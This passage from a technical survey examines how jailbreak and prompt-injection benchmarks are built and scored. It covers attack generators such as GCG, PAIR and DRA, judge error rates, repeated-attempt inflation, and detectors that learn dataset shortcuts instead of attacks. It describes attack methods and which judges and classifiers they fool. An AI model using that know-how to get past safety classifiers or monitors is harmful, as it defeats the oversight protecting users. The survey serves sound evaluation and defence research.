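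Reading comprehension researchers had similar problems several years earlier, when they wanted harder tests because models were doing so well on existing ones. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write questions about short passages and kept only those that a model answered wrongly. They did this separately with three increasingly strong models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

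By design, each source model answered none of its own set of questions exactly right. Copies retrained on the same data with different random seeds answered between 12% and 19% of the test questions exactly right. Some of the difficulty was therefore specific to one copy of the model, but most of it carried over to the retrained copies, which scored far below the 83% that BERT reached on ordinary questions.

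The choice of source model also determined which of the two stronger models did better. After training on all the data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 55.1% to 52.1% on the questions selected against BERT, while BERT beat RoBERTa by 43.0% to 41.6% on those selected against RoBERTa. Both margins are small. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several source models to reduce the dependence on any one.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 18 source models on four existing datasets. They trained simple classifiers on each source model's internal representations and removed the questions that the classifiers usually answered correctly. Stronger source models generally left harder questions. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the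 strongest source model.

All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of source model. Phang and colleagues note that some of this instability is to be expected, because scores on the hardest sets were close to chance and a few answers could change a model's rank.

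Their filter also favoured questions where people disagreed about the correct answer, and stronger source models made this worse. A question can survive the filter because it is hard, ambiguous or recorded with the wrong answer. In the *Beat the AI* experiments, the share of questions that failed a check by other people also rose, from 12% with the weakest source model to 17% with the strongest.

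Keeping only the prompts that a judge marks as successful can also add the judge's mistakes to a jailbreak benchmark. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate prompts really succeed, and the judge marks all of them as successes, along with 5% of the failures. The builder will keep the 50 real jailbreaks and about 48 false ones. Phang and colleagues note that adding source models to their own filter doesn't stop it from favouring contentious items. For jailbreaks, a second judge or a human review of the selected prompts would be more useful.

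### Building a benchmark from successful attacks

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) turned success filtering into a general method for building benchmarks, called JBDistill. They used 200 HarmBench seed goals and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. These "development models", none of which had an added defence, served as source models and helped to select the prompts.

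For the single-turn benchmark, they ran four attack generators. These were TAP, PAP (which rewords requests using persuasion techniques), AutoDAN-Turbo (which discovers and stores attack strategies) and Adversarial Reasoning (which revises prompts using feedback from the target model). They pooled the prompts and compared four ways of selecting 500 of them:

- RandomSelection picks prompts at random.
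- RankBySuccess counts how many development models each prompt breaks and takes the prompts with the highest counts.
- BestPerGoal goes through the seed goals repeatedly and, each time, picks the prompt that breaks the most development models not yet broken on that goal.
- CombinedSelection takes the prompt with the highest count for each goal, then fills the remaining places by RankBySuccess.

Zhang and colleagues judged the results on ten other models, using four measures. Effectiveness is the average attack success rate (ASR) across these models. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals for ASR do not overlap. Coverage is the share of seed goals with at least one prompt in the benchmark. Versatility is the share of seed goals on which at least one prompt succeeds, averaged over the models.

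| Measure | RandomSelection | RankBySuccess | BestPerGoal | CombinedSelection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 53.1% | 81.8% | 73.3% | 80.3% |
| Separability | 86.7% | 71.1% | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Versatility | 66.7% | 66.9% | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| Coverage | 95% | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |

RankBySuccess raises effectiveness by almost 29 points but reduces the number of separable pairs from 39 to 32 out of 45, because the models' scores are close together when most prompts break most models. It also leaves 45 of the 200 seed goals without a prompt, presumably the ones the development models handled best. BestPerGoal keeps every goal and nearly all of the separability, but its effectiveness is somewhat lower.

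This trade-off doesn't always occur. In the multi-turn version, built with four other attack generators, RankBySuccess raised effectiveness from 46.0% to 77.5% and separability from 68.9% to 71.1%. CombinedSelection scored higher on both, at 78.1% and 80.0%.

High separability also doesn't make a benchmark fair. In the invented example, models A and B were equally safe on the full set of candidate prompts, but a benchmark made of prompts that succeeded against A would separate them with great confidence, at 100% and 20%.

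### What the removal tests cover

Zhang and colleagues checked for bias towards the source models by removing either the Llama or the Gemma family from the development models and rebuilding the benchmark with RankBySuccess. If the original benchmark had been unfairly hard for the removed family, other models in that family should have done better on the new one.

| Family removed | Model tested | ASR before | ASR after | Rank before and after |
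|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 93.8% | 93.6% | 6th, 6th |
| Llama | Llama-3-8B-RR | 7.0% | 5.6% | 1st, 1st |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | 90.2% | 88.6% | 5th, 4th |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 96.8% | 8th, 8th |

All four models did slightly better after the removal, but the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that they have no evidence of a significant bias. However, three of the four models still failed on about 90% of the prompts or more, which would make a bias hard to detect. Repeating the test with BestPerGoal, whose prompts are less uniformly successful, might reveal more.

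The multi-turn prompts contain replies from the development models, which could make the prompts work especially well on the models that wrote those replies. A test with Speak Easy, one of the multi-turn generators, found no notable advantage of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how the original benchmark and five variants ranked the ten models. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. It was 0.956 when they doubled the benchmark to 1,000 prompts, 0.911 when they removed Gemma or OLMo, 0.867 when they removed Llama, and 0.822 when they built a new benchmark without any of the original prompts. Each variant therefore changed the order of between one and four of the 45 pairs.

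None of the variants removes an attack generator. In one experiment, the researchers varied the number of generators, but they reported only that effectiveness rose as they added more, not whether the ranking changed. The tests therefore support the claim that no single family of source models determines the ranking, but they do not show whether a single generator does.

Testing this would take little extra work, because the pool of prompts already exists. The builders could drop all the TAP prompts, select another 500 and rank the models again, then do the same for each of the other generators. The test would still cover only a narrow range of attacks, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose generators that produce readable prompts. A perplexity filter would therefore probably catch very little, whichever models or generators the builders removed.

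Nine of the ten tested systems are ordinary models, so the rankings also provide little information about defences. The exception, Llama-3-8B-RR, is Llama 3 with RR, one of the defences that Li and colleagues tested. Its ASR is 7.0%, while the other nine average about 90%. It is not among the 13 models in a wider test, all of which had an ASR above 60%.

RR may be very good at stopping these attacks, or it may score well partly because the prompts came from attacks on undefended models. TAP, for example, stops refining a prompt once it breaks its target, so nothing in its search favours prompts that would also get past RR. Li and colleagues' red-teamers, who could use several turns, broke RR far more often than automated attacks did. The family-removal test can't separate the two explanations, because it changed which undefended models the attacks were developed on and never used RR as a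 source.

A more direct test would add RR to the development models and run the generators against it. The results would then depend heavily on the selection algorithm. RankBySuccess would give a prompt that breaks only RR a count of one and select prompts that break several undefended models ahead of it. BestPerGoal could keep the prompt, because once the prompts selected for a goal have broken the undefended models, only one that breaks RR adds anything new.

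## Why success rates from different attack sources are not on one scale

A benchmark can mislead if it treats all its attack success rates (ASRs) as the same measurement, even if it has a fair mix of sources and its prompts were not selected using a single model. Some attacks get one attempt at each seed goal, while others get hundreds. Judges also make more mistakes on the results of some attacks than on others.

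### One attempt or hundreds

Researchers often count a goal as a success if any attempt at it succeeds. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of success, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt, 39.5% for 50 and 98% for 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two attacks, Generation Exploitation and GCG. Generation Exploitation, a method from 2023, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its response. Its developers sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and gave that one to the judge. On Llama 2 13B Chat, this succeeded for 89% of goals. GCG succeeded for 31%, but the developers sampled only one response per goal, after 500 steps of optimisation.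 They concluded that their method was more effective. A fairer comparison would also count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps worked. Nobody has reported that figure, so Generation Exploitation may still be the better method.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether the settings mattered by sampling 49 responses to each request at every setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose at higher temperatures, which make responses more random. At high temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which can become a large chance over 49 attempts.

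The same effect can reverse the ranking of two defences. Suppose defence A always fails on 5% of goals and never on the rest, while defence B has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal. With one attempt per goal, the ASR is 5% for A and 1% for B. From the sixth attempt on, A has the lower ASR, and with 50 attempts A's is still 5% while B's is 39.5%. An input classifier whose output is always the same for a given prompt behaves like A when an attacker repeats a prompt, while a model that usually but not always refuses behaves more like B.

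The same name can refer to different counting rules. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeds, but the paper on GPTFuzzer, a program that varies jailbreak templates, uses it for the success rate of the single best template. If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first rule gives 100% and the second 10%. Choosing the best template on the same goals used to report its score also makes the result depend partly on luck.

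### Repeating the plain request

Repeated attempts can produce responses that count as successes even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put each of the 160 questions from Chu and colleagues, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. In the original evaluation, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model and most of the others scored below 60%.

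Many questions in the list behind the 83% figure break no usage policy, so the figure is not a rate of harmful answers. Several of the political questions ask whether the model can write campaign material, so a "yes" could count as a violation. In some categories, including adult content, a single plain request succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. A model that usually refuses a question still counts as jailbroken if it answers even once in 50 attempts.

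The two studies also used different judges. The repetition experiment took its judge from Generation Exploitation, whose developers had found that it sometimes marked responses containing only placeholder tokens as harmful, and had filtered those responses out. A temperature of 2.0 makes incoherent text more likely, so the judge may have counted some failures as successes. The experiment still gives good reason to compare any attack that gets *K* attempts with *K* repetitions of the plain request, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. They suggest Best-of-N, which also changes the prompt randomly each time, as a harder baseline.

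### Judges that err more on some sources

A judge has error rates of its own. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. (This FPR is separate from a detector's FPR on harmless prompts.) For a single attempt per goal, with a true success probability of α, the expected result is

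E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose one attack source produces fluent prompts and another produces garbled ones, and both actually succeed on 20% of goals. The judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 on both, but its false positive rate is 0.05 on the fluent attacks and 0.20 on the garbled ones.

- Fluent: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 22%.
- Garbled: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 34%.

The garbled attacks seem half as effective again as the fluent ones, although they are equally effective. With known error rates, anyone can undo the distortion:

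α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 20% for both sources, but it requires estimating the judge's TPR and FPR from human labels for each source separately. The judge's overall accuracy is not enough. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both fail half the time. Its TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, so the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%.

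*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that repeated attempts make false positives worse, because every response is another chance for the judge to be wrong. If a judge had a false positive rate of 1% and its mistakes were independent, an attack that never works would still have a measured success rate of 39.5% after 50 attempts. The real inflation should be smaller, because a judge is likely to misread similar responses in the same way, so its mistakes probably aren't independent.

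*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attacks on four open models and collected human ratings for 6,642 responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. The raters considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefited disproportionately from the judge's false positives.

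The paper's best-known claim, that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip, comes from testing four other judges on responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This sample leaves out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right, so the judges' accuracy on all responses to an attack would be higher. To correct an attack success rate, the researchers multiply it by the share of the judge's positives that people confirm. This correction can only lower the rate, because it ignores real successes that the judge missed.

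### Re-scoring ten attacks

Part of the problem is that "success" is vague. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides scoring guidelines for each of 200 harmful questions. For each question, the guidelines list the specific items and steps that an attacker would need from the answer, 4.3 on average. A language model then checks whether the response contains each one.

The researchers ran ten attacks on up to five models. Some of these attacks had claimed success rates above 90%, but the best average on the 180 core questions was 29%, for AutoDAN. (That average covers only two Llama models, and AutoDAN scored 42% on the newer one.)

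The 90% and 29% figures come from different questions and models as well as different judges, so the drop between them does not measure how wrong the earlier judges were. The new ASR is also the average share of points that the responses contain. A response with two of four points counts as half a success, where a yes-or-no judge might have counted a whole one. A score of 30% could mean complete answers to 30% of the questions or partial answers to all of them.

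The findings about individual attacks matter more for comparing sources, because the judges' errors go in both directions. Earlier judges overrated MultiJail and DRA. MultiJail translates requests, and the responses often answer a different question. DRA hides the request and has the model reassemble it, and the responses often focus on reconstructing the request without ever answering it. The same judges underrated PAIR, because its responses tend to include disclaimers and educational framing that make harmful content look harmless. GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer had similar problems. A benchmark that uses one of these judges would therefore understate the danger of PAIR and overstate that of MultiJail.

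Huang and colleagues also measured how often each judge counted a failed response as a success. The table gives these rates as percentages for three kinds of failure.

| Failed response | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT | PAIR's judge | GuidedBench guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | 36 | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| Rewords the request without answering | 64 | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Misunderstands the request | 22 | 39 | 12 | 7 |

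The figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the responses into these groups and a few responses contained some harmful information. But the judges clearly have different weaknesses. An attack like DRA would probably gain most from the HarmBench judge, and one like MultiJail from StrongREJECT. Judges that only search for keywords are worse still. One that looks for refusal phrases ranked the attacks that need no access to a model's weights in almost the opposite order to the guidelines.

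Huang and colleagues report that the guidelines reduce the variance between evaluator models by at least 76%. Some of this reduction probably comes from averaging. If each check were as noisy as a single overall verdict and the mistakes were independent, averaging 4.3 checks would cut the variance by about 77%. Evaluators can also agree on a wrong answer, so the comparison with human experts is more reassuring. On 700 responses, the main evaluator agreed with two experts 97% and 95% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time.

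### Noise from the rest of the pipeline

Beyer and colleagues trace further differences to the datasets, the attack programs and the final scoring. The datasets are small, and researchers often test on only part of them, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 prompts, so the margins of error are wide.

Small details in an attack program can matter as much as the choice of attack. Llama 2 begins each response with an invisible whitespace token. GCG succeeded on 91% of goals within 250 steps when Beyer and colleagues included that token in its target string, and on 63% when they left it out. On Llama 3.1 8B, reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision produced rates between 71% and 85%, and leaving out the system prompt reduced the rate to 47%. "GCG", like "PAIR", can therefore mean different things in different papers. Attacks without a target string avoid the whitespace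 problem, so a careless implementation makes some sources look weaker than others.

Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and had two judges score more than five million responses. The HarmBench judge gave higher attack success rates than the StrongREJECT judge, as expected from its looser criteria, but the gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. Without human labels, the test can't show which judge was more accurate.

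Defences can also change how often a judge is wrong. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges produce more false positives on models with circuit breakers, a type of defence that includes RR. These errors would make such a defence look weaker than it is. They also re-examined a comparison of two models on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 safe on about 88% of the prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 79%, a highly significant difference. Human reviewers rated them safe on 92% and 90%, a difference that is not significant.

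Beyer and colleagues concede that noisy tests have not stopped progress in other fields, and that a small dataset can be enough when an effect is large. That is fair for an attack that raises the attack success rate from 10% to 90%, but defences near the top of a leaderboard are often only a few points apart.

### What to hold equal

Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate. But the budget can be in attempts, computation or money, and the choice can favour different attacks. Their figures for GCG and PAIR show how much it matters. (A forward pass is one run of a model to predict the next token, and a backward pass calculates gradients.)

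| Per seed goal | GCG, default settings | PAIR, up to 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that the judge scores | 1 | 60 |
| Forward passes, without judging | 256,000 | 60,000 |
| Backward passes | 500 | 0 |

PAIR gets 60 times as many attempts as GCG, but GCG gets more than four times as many forward passes as PAIR.

With **equal attempts**, every source gets the same number of responses from the target, and the judge has the same number of chances to produce a false positive for each source. This comparison fits an attacker who faces rate limits or the risk of a ban. But it doesn't count work done beforehand. GCG can search hundreds of thousands of candidates on a copy of the model and then use a single attempt on the target. It also doesn't account for how noticeable the attempts are, although a provider could more easily spot hundreds of nearly identical prompts than one polished one.

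**Equal compute** counts that search toward each attacker's limit, measured in GPU time or arithmetic operations. It works best for comparing programs that run on open models, because outsiders can't measure how much computation a closed model uses. GPU time also depends partly on how efficient the code is. People and template libraries use hardly any computation, so this rule would let them make almost unlimited attempts.

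**Equal money** can combine rented hardware, fees for closed models and wages in one figure. It is probably the closest of these measures to the limits real attackers face, but it depends on prices. If a company halves its fees, the same budget buys twice as many attempts, and its model may look less safe even though the model hasn't changed.

**A curve of success against budget** avoids having to choose one budget. In the example of defences A and B, it would show the lines crossing between the fifth and sixth attempts, which a score at any single budget would hide. For attacks that simply repeat independent attempts, one large experiment supplies the whole curve. If *c* of *n* attempts at a goal succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

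1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. PAIR's attempts build on one another, so its testers would have to record the round in which each success came. Few published results allow anyone to draw such a curve afterwards, because that requires a detailed log of every attempt. A curve still needs a unit for its horizontal axis, and the judge's false positives push it upwards as attempts accumulate, even for an attack that never works.

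Human effort is hard to put on any of these scales. Li and colleagues allowed a red-teamer 30 minutes per goal, which would cost $30 at an assumed wage of $60 an hour. A GCG run takes about 20 minutes on a graphics processor, which would cost 67 cents at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so $30 would pay for about 45 runs. But the wage leaves out the years the red-teamer spent learning the job, and many jailbreak writers are hobbyists who charge nothing.

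Inventing an attack is even harder to price than time. A template that takes 40 hours to devise costs $2,400 at the same wage. Charging all of that to one goal makes the attack very expensive, but spreading it over the 240 HarmBench goals in the study by Li and colleagues brings it down to $10 per goal. Once the template is on a public website, the next attacker pays nothing for it.

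## When a detector learns to recognise the dataset

Tests of input classifiers avoid the problem of unreliable judges, because every prompt already has a label, malicious or harmless. But a classifier can learn to predict the labels without learning to recognise attacks. Suppose a benchmark combines a dataset of jailbreaks with a dataset of office emails. Any trait that separates the two datasets also predicts the label. A classifier could score perfectly by treating every prompt with a greeting and signature as harmless, but it would then miss an attack hidden in an email.

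Fomin's benchmark has 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two that share a system prompt, which leaves 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Someone who knew only which dataset each prompt came from, and always guessed that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

Some of the traits are easy to spot. Mosscap, for example, is a collection of attempts to extract a password. In Fomin's version, every prompt is malicious and follows the same system prompt about a secret password. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, found that classifiers trained on loosely assembled data tended to rely on fragments of words such as "secret", "password" and "confidential", which also appear in harmless messages, such as those from people who have forgotten their own password.

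### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin's probe takes as input activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes a prompt. In the main experiment, they come from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the end of the user's message. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

Fomin tested this detector in two ways. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation shuffles all the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. Prompts from the same dataset therefore appear in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) instead tests on each dataset in turn after training on the others.

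The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
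|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama, the share of pairs in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, or 22 times as many.

The gap varies widely between datasets. Accuracy on Mosscap fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when Fomin left it out of training. On jayavibhav, a half-malicious collection named after its uploader, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, but on SafeGuard, another mixed collection, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. These comparisons are approximate because the two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset. The results also depend on the model. The detector caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the responses of software tools, when it used Llama's activations, but none when it used activations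 from the smaller Qwen model.

Datasets with only one label don't account for the whole gap. On five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, average accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO.

Part of the fall in AUC may come from how Fomin pools the scores. Under LODO, each dataset's scores come from a different classifier, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Pooling therefore counts some differences in scale as detection errors, although a company using a single threshold would have a similar problem with unfamiliar prompts.

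### What the gap does and doesn't show

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time with the raw activations that the main detector uses, and 96.6% of the time with activations that a sparse autoencoder had converted into a large set of more interpretable features. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The activations clearly contain the information needed for a shortcut, but a detector might not use it.

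To look for shortcuts, Fomin measured how much of a feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing from training. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on everything, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ ( *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ ).

Fomin classes 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama as shortcuts because they kept less than half their weight in the worst case. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and other reasonable cut-offs give between 7 and 28 shortcuts.

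Removing the 14 features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Part of the gap could arise because a held-out dataset contains a kind of attack that no other dataset covers, or because its creators had a different idea of what counts as malicious.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included training the detector against a second network that predicts which dataset a prompt came from, giving small datasets more weight, and deleting the shortcut features. Their effects on the overall LODO result ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, though Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively.

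Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset was the worst remedy. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. Deleting random directions had almost no effect, so the signals for the dataset and for the attack seem to overlap. This is expected for InjecAgent, where every prompt has an injection in a tool's response.

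### Splitting by date

LODO tests a detector on an unfamiliar collection, but a company that deploys a detector also wants to know how well it will work on next month's prompts. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on early prompts and tested them on later ones. Their dataset covers ten months of 2023 and has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts.

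The harmless prompts are dated user messages from WildChat, but most of the jailbreaks come from simulated traffic. Piet and colleagues collected 188 archived snapshots of the website Jailbreak Chat, which recorded users' votes on 76 suitable templates. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks. On average, half the draws favoured templates with many votes, to represent novices, and the rest favoured templates that were gaining votes quickly, to represent experienced users. This produced 3,000 jailbreaks, and forums and similar sites supplied another 900. Nearly all were templates without a request, so the researchers added a different harmful request to each.

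A detector trained on data from the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week, using either correct labels or labels from the previous week's detector. The table gives detection rates over the whole period.

| Detector | At a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
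| Retrained weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly, its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Retraining thus recovered nearly all the performance lost to ageing, without new human labels. But the detector needs enough labelled data at the start. A detector that started with only one week of labelled data and was retrained on its own labels had a detection rate of 97.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly worse than the 98.0% without retraining.

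The detector ages slowly partly because popular templates stay in the daily draw, so later months contain many prompts that the first month's detector was trained on. A test on new templates alone might show a steeper decline. Splitting by date also does not remove the shortcut between datasets. In every month, the harmless prompts come from WildChat and nearly all the jailbreaks come from websites that collect them, so a detector can still do well by learning to tell these sources apart.

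### A dataset is not a generator

Leaving out a dataset doesn't necessarily leave out the attack source behind it. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both use PAIR, so a detector tested on JailbreakBench's PAIR prompts might have trained on hundreds of similar ones from HarmBench. Their style would be familiar even if the individual prompts were new. As Fomin notes, leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation understates the problem in deployment when datasets share a methodology. One dataset can also contain prompts from several generators. Leaving it out removes several sources at once, and a low score doesn't show which of them caused it.

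Fomin measured something close to this by leaving whole categories out of training. AdvBench and HarmBench both supply plain harmful requests. The detector caught 71.1% of these requests when only one of the two datasets was missing from training, but 44.6% when both were missing. Detection rates for jailbreaks and indirect injections each fell by only about one point. However, the categories were types of attack, and each type can include prompts from several generators.

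Piet and colleagues ran a more direct test. Their dataset of human-written jailbreaks contains no prompts from GCG or AutoDAN, so they generated 24 GCG suffixes and 32 AutoDAN suffixes and combined each with 50 harmful requests. The retrained detector, which had caught nearly all the dated jailbreaks, flagged 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. (Two attack programs have the name AutoDAN, and the mention of suffixes suggests that this may not be the one that evolves human-written templates.)

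All these prompts included a harmful request, so the detector had apparently learned to recognise jailbreak wording rather than harmful content. Its training data encouraged this, because harmful requests from WildChat counted as harmless unless they came with a jailbreak.

A second detector in the same study ignores style. After the model gives a harmful answer, the detector replaces the request in the prompt with ten other harmful ones and checks whether the model answers those too. It flagged 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. It did worse than the retrained detector on the dated jailbreaks, catching 81.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, partly because it ignores attempts that fail.

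### What the harmless prompts reward

Harmless prompts determine what a detector can get away with. Take a crude detector that flags every prompt with role-play in it. If it detects a share *D* of attacks and flags a share *F* of harmless prompts, its AUC is

(1 + *D* − *F*) / 2.

Suppose 90% of the attacks in a benchmark use role-play, but only 1% of the harmless prompts do, because most of the harmless ones are homework questions and recipes. A detector that flags all role-play and nothing else would have an AUC of 0.945. If 90% of the harmless prompts also used role-play, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. If only 5% did, its AUC would still be 0.925. A few harmless prompts that resemble attacks therefore barely affect the AUC, and readers can see the false-positive rate on those prompts only if researchers report it separately.

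Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in real detectors in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the activations of several models, using one harmless and one malicious dataset at a time. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. A simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs usually scored above 95%, so the task hardly required an understanding of harm.

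The activation classifiers did very badly on datasets they weren't trained on, catching between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench's requests. This may be partly because HarmBench's requests are phrased as instructions, like the harmless training prompts from Alpaca, while the malicious training prompts were mostly questions. Training on only two datasets is also an extreme case. Fomin's detector, trained on 16, caught 42.8% of HarmBench's requests.

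In a further experiment, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the classifiers flagged only 0% to 17%. They had evidently learned the phrasing of the malicious datasets. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to "kill" a computer process.

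In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a set of harmless sentences that resemble prompt injections. They ranked words by frequency in harmless prompts and in injections, and selected those that ranked much higher in the injections. A language model and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, leaving a list of trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, split equally between those with one, two and three trigger words. Four open-source detectors each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences.

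Li and Liu's own detector did much better, but the test may favour it. They ran an early version on each word and word fragment in its vocabulary separately, noted which ones it flagged, and had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless training examples containing them. GPT-4o-mini had also written NotInject, using a similar method. The training and test sentences are different, but they come from the same model even if NotInject is left out of the training data.

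Newer guardrails do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guardrail had the most false positives, flagging 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.7% of those with three, and ShieldGemma flagged none at all. But most of these guardrails are built to detect harmful content, so a word like "ignore" is less likely to trigger them than a detector of prompt injections. Li and Liu had already found in 2024 that Llama Guard 3 did well on NotInject but missed many attacks.

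WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-style prompts would be a harder test, because they imitate whole attacks rather than single words. Training a model on such prompts greatly reduced its refusals of them, but that result doesn't show how well separate detectors would handle them. Fomin's benchmark includes 2,210 WildJailbreak prompts, about a tenth of them harmless, but reports only one accuracy figure for the whole set, 78.6%. A detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 90.5% while misclassifying every harmless one, so readers can't infer the false positive rate from the 78.6%.

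Matching can also improve the training data. Corll pairs malicious and harmless prompts that have the same language and a similar format, length and topic, so that these traits no longer predict the label. When Corll varied the share of matched data in training, the F1 score rose from 0.788 with no matched data to 0.837 with only matched data. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

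A later version of Corll's classifier, trained on 5,000 matched prompts, caught 96% of attacks in a test where a small version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 44%. But the 524 test prompts came from Corll's own curated collection, and LODO is meant to replace this kind of test.

### Prompts that the detector may have seen

Test prompts can also end up in the training data, which is called contamination. This can happen by accident when developers build both sets from the same public collections. Corll compared the texts and found that 18.6% of the test prompts were also in the unmatched training data, and 7% were in an early matched version.

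If a detector remembers a share *c* of the test prompts and is right on a share *a* of the others, its accuracy is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

With *c* = 0.186 and *a* = 0.8, the detector scores 83.7% instead of 80%. This difference is enough to change the ranking of two similar detectors, but far too small to explain most of the failures described above.

Many detectors are also built on language models that may have seen public test sets in pretraining. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's report on its own detector, calls this exposure almost certain for several well-known prompt-injection datasets but doesn't measure it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence of such exposure for general benchmarks. Given one question from a test set, some base models wrote out other questions from it with their answers, including a typo in the original. The study covers four models and 20 benchmarks,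 none of which test guardrails.

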